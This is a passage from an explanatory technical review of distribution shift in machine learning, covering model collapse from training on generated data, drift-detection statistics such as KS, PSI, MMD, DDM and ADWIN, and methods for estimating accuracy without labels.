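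In a 400-round lending simulation, the cautious version came closer to the full-data stable model than any alternative tested, including training only on accepted applicants. Adding data from earlier rounds to that simpler approach made almost no difference. In the main tests, however, the method used the true limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. A lender that uses a strict cutoff can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, so it would need outside knowledge or have to accept some people at random. Setting the limit 50% too high or too low barely affected the loss in the simulation.

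### Evidence from real systems

The experiments behind this theory use real records but simulate people's responses with a formula. Perdomo and colleagues used data on 18,357 borrowers. In each round, the simulated borrowers changed three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the response was weak and failed to converge when it was strong. A version that took only one small training step per round also converged for weak responses, even though none of the tested values met the theory's condition for that version to converge. The condition can therefore be stricter than necessary. The researchers chose the strength of the response themselves, so the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real borrowers react.

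Lee and Zrnic also simulated the response, as did Valdrighi and colleagues. Hardt's paper and Farina and Perdomo's paper contain proofs but no experiments. The jump in Wisconsin's graduation rates is evidence that a real population responds to a cutoff, but it does not show what happens over repeated retraining.

The basic theory also assumes that a model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But a borrower who went bankrupt under one model will not recover just because the lender brings back an earlier one, and old records stay in the policing urn. Some extensions allow for such lasting effects, but organisations applying the theory must still measure how sensitive their data is to the model. They could compare the data from two deployed models, but if the models ran one after the other, drift from other causes would distort the estimate.

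## Generative models trained on their own output

Generative models, such as language models and image generators, learn a probability distribution from examples and draw new examples from it. Because their outputs are text and images, they can directly change future training data. People publish some of these outputs online, developers collect web pages to train the next model, and that model learns partly from the output of earlier ones.

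Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds of training on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

### Why rare content disappears first

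Finite samples often miss rare things. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times and never getting a 2, which happens 16% of the time. If someone reweights the die to match those ten rolls, it will never produce a 2.

If a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. For a phrase in one of every 100 documents, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. A model that copied the observed frequencies would never generate a missing phrase, so later models trained on its output could not relearn it. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simple setting only one item eventually remains. An item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

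Language models give every possible next word some probability, so rare text becomes rarer without becoming impossible. They also make errors unrelated to sampling. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or training may not find the best fit. Many systems also favour likely outputs when they generate text, which removes rare content from the next model's training data.

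### How a bell curve narrows

The normal distribution, or bell curve, allows an exact calculation. Each generation draws n samples from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean x̄:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so this estimate is too low on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the previous variance. After t generations, the expected variance is

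(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²,

where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations.

If the data were heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, that would reduce the standard deviation to about 6 cm. If the average stayed the same, the share of people more than 20 cm above it would fall from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100.

The mean also drifts, because each generation's mean differs from the last by chance and nothing pulls it back towards the true value. Refitting a model to unlimited samples of its own output would return the same model, so every model would be performatively stable, however wrong it was. With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared error of the mean after 100 generations is 63% of the original variance, exactly equal to the variance the curve has lost.

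Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes each variance estimate unbiased but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance.

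Variance shrinks slowly when samples are large. With a million samples per generation, the expected loss of variance after 100 generations is 0.01%. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that shrinking variance is therefore rarely a practical concern, but that the quality and diversity of generated images can decline much sooner.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

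Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which was small by 2024 standards. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated the process.

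Perplexity on real articles was 34 for the model trained on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options among which a model is choosing each token. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. In both versions, the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Such searching tends to leave out unusual text, which may have contributed to the losses.

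### Replacing old data or keeping it

The main experiment discarded all real text after the first generation, but new web pages do not replace old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this "replace" method with "accumulate", in which each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. Accumulating also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic datasets. Performance still declined, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that served as real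 data in these tests.

Linear regression shows why keeping old data helps. In the version analysed, each model labels the same inputs, with random noise added, and the next model learns from those labels. The table gives the expected error relative to the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
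| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Long run | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

When data accumulates across generations, the labels added in generation i make up 1/i of the data at that point. Their noise therefore adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and that there are more examples than input features.

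For the bell curve, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found that the expected variance under accumulate settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

| Samples per generation | Variance left after 100 generations, replace | Variance left in the long run, accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.8% |

Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and again found collapse under replace but not under accumulate. Because training on an ever-growing pool takes more and more compute, they then trained each model on a fixed-size random sample of all the data collected so far. Losses were higher than with the full pool but lower than under replace, and they usually levelled off.

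*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) showed that, for simple models, discarding old data is safe if new datasets grow fast enough. If the sample used to fit the bell curve started at 100 points and doubled each generation, about 98% of the variance would survive indefinitely.

### Whether accumulation prevents collapse or delays it

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In a 2023 experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only an increase without limit, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the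 term in 28 papers.

A model can lose details even when its average error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photos of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when they kept the original photos and added each model's output to the training data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

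Other disagreements concern what the proofs assume. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood for a broad class of models whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters. If each generation adds enough samples, the latest model stays close to the true distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples needed grows only slowly with the number of generations.

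But Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models for which accumulation fails. In one example, the first model fits the real data extremely well, yet the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though it trains on all the original data. These examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions of their positive result, at least approximately. Still, the examples show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

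Research on "strong model collapse" by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues concluded more pessimistically that even a little synthetic data can do significant harm. Barzilai and Shamir point out that its setting is different. The model is not repeatedly retrained on its own output, and some of the training labels come from a source that is wrong. More data in the same proportions does not fix that error. If 1% of the numbers in an average come from a source that runs 10 units too high, the average will be about 0.1 too high, however many numbers it includes.

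Fresh real data in every round may not be enough either. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, trained on a share α of fresh data and otherwise on the latest model's output. The effect of an error made m generations ago is multiplied by (1 − α)²ᵐ. If every generation makes errors of the same size, their effects add up to 5.3 times one generation's error when 10% of the data is fresh, and 1.3 times when half is. The total stays finite but cannot reach zero while each generation makes new errors. In a simulation, the output spread out steadily over 20 generations with 10% fresh data and remained stable with 90%.

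### How quickly real data can run out

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the exact condition for the bell curve when all data accumulates and nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. Let rₜ be the real share of the batch added in round t, and wₜ the batch's share of all the data so far. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

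r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞.

Each term is the share of the whole pool that is both new and real. If all batches are the same size, wₜ is roughly 1/t, so the real share may shrink to zero, but only very slowly.

| Real share of batch t | Batch 100 | Batch 10,000 | Converges to the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 11% | Yes |
| 1/√t | 10% | 1% | No |
| 1/t | 1% | 0.01% | No |

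Turgeman and Tirer proved that when the condition fails, the expected squared error of the mean still never exceeds twice its value after the first fit, even if no more real data arrives.

Meeting the condition can also be of little practical use. If less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the data roughly halves the squared error, as with real data alone. When 90% is generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and when 99% is generated, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In a test with an image generator and small photos, mixing in real images always improved on the first model, but the improvement eventually stopped when most of each batch was generated.

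### Filtering and checking generated data

Removing generated samples would help most when they are the majority. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, with a million samples and batches that are 90% to 95% generated, the mixed pool is only about as useful as one-thousandth of its real samples would be on their own. But removing the generated samples would recover this loss only if detection were perfect, and no reliable detection method exists yet.

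Developers can watermark their models' output with a hidden statistical signal so that others can filter out that text. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list watermarking among the proposed remedies, but it can't identify text from models that don't use it. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Its approach includes a measure that focuses on rare content, because averages can hide the loss of such content.

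Developers also generate training data on purpose and can check it before use. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining on synthetic data does not cause collapse if an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, checks the data. The verifier adds information that the generator lacks. For example, running a program can show that it fails, even if the model that wrote it rated it likely to be correct.

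A verifier that filters a model's output can only select from the samples the model produces, so it cannot restore content the model no longer generates. Filtering can also introduce selection bias. If the verifier rejects unusual but valid samples more often than ordinary ones, the next model's training data will contain too few unusual samples.

In experiments on small photos, Shi and colleagues found that early models created new images, but after several generations of replacing the training data with generated images, the models could only copy what they were trained on. The generated images had formed tight clusters, which made them easier to memorise. Choosing more varied training images slowed the shift towards copying and improved image quality.

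### Evidence from web-scale training

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a set of children's stories containing 470 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, about 30,000 times as many. Results from small experiments may not carry over to training at that scale, where developers also filter their data and add new sources.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions are unlikely to come true because developers have been using more computing power, more data and better data for each new model, instead of training only on the last model's output. This argument rests on industry trends rather than on measurements of how generated web pages affect a model. The researchers still consider the loss of rare content a serious threat.

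In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training language models from scratch on mixtures with different shares of synthetic text. The higher the synthetic share, the worse the models performed. The experiment tests the effect of contamination in a single round of training, not repeated training over many generations.

Generative models have kept improving while generated text has spread online, which is evidence against a rapid, general collapse. But better training methods and more computing power could be offsetting some harm from generated data, and a model could improve on average while getting worse on rare subjects. To separate these effects, developers would have to train otherwise identical models on web data with and without the generated pages, then test them on both rare and common subjects.

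## Detecting that incoming data has changed

Most teams check for distribution shift, whatever its cause, by comparing recent inputs with a reference set. The reference set is usually held-out data from the time of training, and the recent inputs come from a window, such as the last 1,000 patients. If the inputs have many features, teams may first reduce each input to a few numbers. They then calculate a statistic that measures how much the two samples differ and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. In a two-sample test, the threshold depends on how much two samples from the same distribution would differ by chance.

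The reference set can stay fixed or move. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses both. A moving reference is the window just before the current one, which helps show when a change happened. But it can miss a gradual change, such as the share of older patients rising by half a percentage point a month, because neighbouring windows never differ much. A fixed reference reveals the accumulated change, but it also keeps triggering alarms about changes the team already knows about.

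### Four ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of reference cases at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share among new cases. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If 60% of reference patients but only 45% of new ones are aged 50 or under, D for age is at least 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone produces a D above about 0.061 only 5% of the time.

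Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit models, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. They divide a feature into groups, such as income bands. If group j made up a share qⱼ of the reference data and makes up a share pⱼ of the new data, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

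A move from a 50/50 split to 60/40 gives 0.1 × ln(1.2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

These limits don't depend on the sample size. With ten equal groups, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time for 100 new customers, but almost never for 10,000.

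Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a similarity function, or kernel, such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

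If both samples come from the same distribution, a case resembles the other sample as much as its own, so the statistic is close to zero. To find the threshold, the team repeatedly shuffles the cases between the two samples and recalculates the statistic.

MMD can detect changes in how features combine. Suppose two yes/no features always agree in the reference data and always disagree in the new data, but each is still "yes" half the time. Testing each feature separately would miss the change. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between them, so MMD², which is twice the difference here, is 0.40.

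The fourth method trains a classifier to tell reference cases from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. In the hospital example, a classifier using only age could assign younger patients to the original hospital and older ones to the clinic. It would correctly classify 90% of the hospital's patients and 50% of the clinic's, or 70% overall. Random guessing would get at least 70 out of 100 patients right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

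One test for change is to train a classifier to tell new data from old. The classifier also shows which inputs are most typical of the new data. The Discriminative Drift Detector repeats the test on a sliding window and signals a change when the classifier's AUC reaches a set level (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*).

### Testing many features at once

If a team tests 100 independent features at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the team would test each feature at 0.05%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, even if the features are correlated.

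The correction makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the KS statistic for a feature has to exceed about 0.091 instead of 0.061. Summarizing each case with fewer numbers before testing limits this loss of sensitivity, but may discard the information that has changed.

Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of reducing the data in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard ten-class image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos). They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed images of one class, and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Most of these changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They then tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level.

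| What the test compared | Test | Shifts detected with 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained classifier's probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Summary from an untrained neural network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| A trained classifier's chosen labels | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
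| Old images against new ones | Classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was to run a KS test on each of the ten output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier trained on the source data. Zachary Lipton and colleagues had earlier explained why this should work under label shift. Each class still produces the same mix of outputs as before, so if those mixes are distinct enough, any change in the class proportions changes the overall mix of outputs.

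But most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts, and Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the method worked so well on them. It probably did so partly because it runs fewer tests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.006% for at least one pixel. With ten probabilities, the limit is 0.5%. Probabilities also contain more information than the chosen label. A noisy image of a 7 may still get the label 7, but with less confidence.

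Even this method missed many subtle shifts. With 100 images, it detected the strongest noise in 63% of tests, the removal of images from one class in 7%, and the weakest noise in 3%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 100%, 70% and 10%. The method cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the classifier's outputs unchanged.

### Windows and single inputs

A larger window makes a shift easier to detect but takes longer to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) studied this trade-off in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photos and tested them on others, as might happen when a drone flies over a new region. A small network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections.

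The researchers tested eight window-based detectors from two open-source libraries, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection rates generally rose with window size, but more for some detectors than for others. One detector did well with only 16 images, while another missed most shifts until the window was larger. These rates cover only windows that contained a shift, so they do not show how often each detector raises false alarms.

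The delay is the time needed to fill the window plus the time needed to run the test. A drone that takes one photo a second needs over a minute to collect 64 photos. The study measured only the running time of the test, and found that the same KS test ran faster in one library than in the other.

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input separately, so it can flag an unusual one without waiting for others to arrive. A simple score is the classifier's confidence, and inputs with low confidence count as unusual. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training examples, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction.

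Single-input detectors and window tests find different problems. At the original hospital, one patient in ten is older, so a detector that scores patients one by one would not rate an older patient as unusual, even if that share rose to half. A window test would detect the change in the mix. But if a technician uploads one X-ray upside down, a test on 1,000 X-rays will almost certainly miss it, while a single-input detector might catch it.

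On the aerial photos, six single-input methods had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77 for telling new images from familiar ones. They took less than four milliseconds per image, but their false-positive rates were 83% to 88% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

Averaging scores over several images makes such weak evidence much stronger. If the scores of old and new images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means that their averages are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. The average score of 16 images has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same gap is about 3.8 of these smaller standard deviations.

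### Checking continuously

A team that runs one test a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but monitoring usually has no planned end. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks.

Kuang and Xia (2026) base a test for distribution shift on betting in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on where each new case will rank among the reference cases. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the test raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

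With a very large reference set, one possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the new case is above the reference median and by 0.5 if it is below. Without a shift, the average factor is 1. If a shift puts 80% of cases above the old median, the wealth typically grows by about 20% per case, rising from 1 to 20 in about 16 cases.

Smaller reference sets need a correction because the test uses the same set again and again. The n reference cases divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. If Nⱼ of the first t − 1 new cases fell into gap j, the chance that the next one does so is

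(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

A gap that already contains many cases is probably wide, so more cases are likely to fall in it. Kuang and Xia proved that this formula is exact when nothing has changed, and used it to set fair odds.

Many earlier sequential tests add each new case to the reference set. After a shift, the set fills up with shifted cases, so later ones look less unusual. Kuang and Xia compared their test with a standard test of this kind on photos with severe artificial corruption, scoring each photo by how evenly a classifier spread its probabilities. With 20 clean reference photos, their test needed 28 corrupted photos to reach an 80% chance of detecting the shift, while the standard test needed 176. With 50 reference photos, their test needed 20 and the standard test needed 40.

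The choice of bet determines which shifts the test can detect. A bet on high or low ranks gains nothing on average if values spread out equally in both directions. In simulations of a 50% increase in spread, this bet almost never detected the change within 1,000 cases, while a bet on the distance from the middle almost always did. A team can split its starting wealth between the two bets and keep the same limit on false alarms.

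A small reference set also limits what any such test can detect. Suppose 20 reference cases come from a bell curve, and the average of the incoming data then rises by half a standard deviation. Kuang and Xia's bound implies that a test that keeps the false alarm rate to 5% or less for every possible distribution has at most a 72% chance of detecting this change. This holds even with unlimited new data, because 20 cases describe the old distribution only roughly. With 100 reference cases, the maximum is above 99.9%.

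The guarantee assumes that, without a shift, all cases are independent draws from one distribution. A hospital that treats different kinds of patients at weekends would violate this assumption even if nothing had changed since training.

### Following the error rate

If correct labels arrive soon after the predictions, a team can monitor the model's errors directly and so detect concept shift as well. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, applies a rule from industrial quality control. After i cases with an error rate pᵢ, the standard deviation of that rate is

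sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate, pᵢ, and the standard deviation of that rate, sᵢ. It stores their values from the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The developers then train a new model on the cases since the warning.

For the hospital model, suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 patients, with an error rate of 7.5% and a standard deviation of 0.83 points. If the error rate among later patients jumps to 17.5%, DDM typically gives a warning after about 90 of them and declares drift after about 200. If the model had already seen 10,000 patients, DDM would need about 550 later patients to declare drift, because the long history dilutes the new errors. RDDM, a later version, discards old cases for this reason. EDDM, another version,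 tracks the number of cases between errors, which helps it detect gradual changes but makes it more sensitive to noise.

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested the original method in *Learning with Drift Detection*, using Australian electricity prices from 1996 to 1998. A decision tree trained on all past data had an error rate of 18.7% when predicting price changes on the last day, compared with 10.4% for a tree trained only on the data that DDM selected. An extensive search over starting dates for the training data, using the correct answers for the test day, also achieved 10.4% at best. On census data from a single point in time, DDM never declared drift.

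ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and changes its length automatically. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It looks for a way to split the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁ cases, so that their error rates differ by more than

ε = √[(1/2m) ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

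If ADWIN finds a large enough difference between older and newer errors, it drops the older cases. A smaller δ reduces false alarms but means that only a larger difference will be detected. Because ADWIN can compare the latest errors with all earlier ones, a long stable history does not dilute the latest errors as it does in DDM.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten such detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms than most. DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones, and no detector was best on every measure. The researchers left every detector at its default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

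A detector's results also depend on the model it monitors. On one artificial dataset, DDM raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 cases when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, but about once every 1,400 with a decision tree.

Late labels delay the detection of changes in P(Y|X) by the same amount. In *What Changed?* (2026), a detector took 1,300 cases to find such a change with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delay did not affect its detection of changes in the inputs, which needs no labels.

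### Changes that matter and changes that don't

An alarm about the inputs does not identify the cause of the change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of model monitoring, gives the example of a shop that predicts which customers will leave and finds a sudden drop in recorded page visits by younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers caused the drop, the shop can wait. If a competitor's sale caused it, the model may need retraining. If the records are faulty, engineers have to repair the software that collects them. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) offers a partial remedy by describing a shift as a simple movement of a few features or groups.

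With enough data, a two-sample test will also detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now. With 100,000 new customers, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. They suggest instead measuring the size of the change by dividing the difference in each group's share by √(q(1 − q)), where q is that share. This measure does not depend on the number of customers. Here it is 0.01, far below the 0.1 they recommend as a limit for the weighted average over all groups.

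A large change in the data can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of objects taken from one side and tested it on photos taken from the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between MNIST's training and test images, in which the sixes slant slightly differently, and judged it harmless.

The hospital examples show how poorly the size of a shift can predict the harm. The model's original error rate was 7.5%.

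| Change | PSI for age group | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients are older | 0.88 | 17.5% |
| Outbreak | 0.13 | 17.5% |
| Broader definition of the disease | 0 | 17.5% |
| All patients are younger | Infinite | 5% |

The PSI is infinite in the last row because one group is now empty, yet this is the only change that makes the model more accurate. Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones requires labels or further assumptions.

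Small harmful changes can also escape detection. Suppose a faulty device corrupts the readings of 1% of patients, and the model is wrong about all of them. The fault can shift any feature's cumulative distribution by at most one percentage point. A KS test of a single feature would need about 37,000 cases in each sample for a gap of that size to pass the 5% threshold. Testing those patients separately would make the fault much easier to find, but the team would have to know which group to check. Testing every group would require stricter thresholds or produce more false alarms.

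## Estimating errors when labels are late or missing

A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, tests on inputs can show that its applicants have changed, but not whether its model has become less accurate. Showing this requires labels or an assumption, because a change in P(Y|X) alone, like the hospital's broader definition of the disease, leaves the inputs and predictions as they were. Every estimate below depends on an assumption about how the data changed or how the model's outputs relate to its errors.

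### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest method uses the model's average confidence on the new data as its estimated accuracy. This assumes that the model is still calibrated, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time.

Suppose the hospital model is 95% confident in its prediction for every younger patient and 70% confident for every older one, and that these figures match its accuracy for each group at the original hospital.

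| Change | Error estimated from average confidence | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Half the patients are older | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Outbreak | 11% | 17.5% |
| Broader definition of the disease | 7.5% | 17.5% |

The estimate fails in the last two rows because the model's accuracy within an age group has changed and its confidence has not.

Many models are overconfident even on familiar data. The difference of confidences corrects for this by starting from the accuracy that developers measured on labelled source data:

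estimated target accuracy = source accuracy + (average target confidence − average source confidence).

If the hospital model were four percentage points too confident about everyone, average confidence would put the clinic's error at 13.5%, while the difference of confidences would give the correct 17.5%. The difference of confidences assumes that the model is equally overconfident in both places. That assumption failed badly for the image classifiers tested on unseen subtypes, whose accuracy fell much further than their confidence.

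Garg and colleagues proposed a third method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). Developers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the model's validation error, such as 10%. If 25% of new cases then fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. ATC assumes that the share of cases below the threshold also equals the error rate on the target data, but those cases don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong.

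Garg and colleagues proved this in a simple setting with two features, one that always indicates the right class and one spuriously correlated with the class. If only the strength of the spurious correlation changes, ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy as the data grows. If the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the new data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

They compared the methods on images and text. They also trained two copies of a model with different random seeds and used the share of cases on which the copies agreed as the accuracy estimate. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for models calibrated on source data. For ATC, they replaced confidence with a score based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes.

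| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unseen subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

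ATC was the most accurate in all six rows, but its errors on unseen subtypes are too large for most decisions. A team that relied on an estimated accuracy of 80% might have a model that was right 62% of the time. Without labels, the team may also not know that its new data contains unseen subtypes.

### Agreement on the line

Where Miller and colleagues' linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data holds, a team can use the line to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old. Fitting the line normally requires labels from the new data, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to fit it without them.

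They measured how often two models make the same prediction, which requires no labels. Where the models' accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreement rates of pairs of models. For neural networks, the two lines also had almost the same slope and intercept. A team can therefore fit

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

to many pairs of models, then use the same a and b to convert a model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, which makes the relationship straighter.

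For example, researchers collected CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photos, to reproduce CIFAR-10. The agreement line between the two datasets had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, that line predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

ALine-D, a refined version of the method, also uses how often the model being evaluated agrees with each of the others on the new data. Its average error was at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight datasets where the lines fitted well, and 3.9 on the eighth. ATC did about as well on most of them. On tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photos from new cameras, where the lines fitted poorly, ALine-D was off by about 5 points and ATC by about 12.

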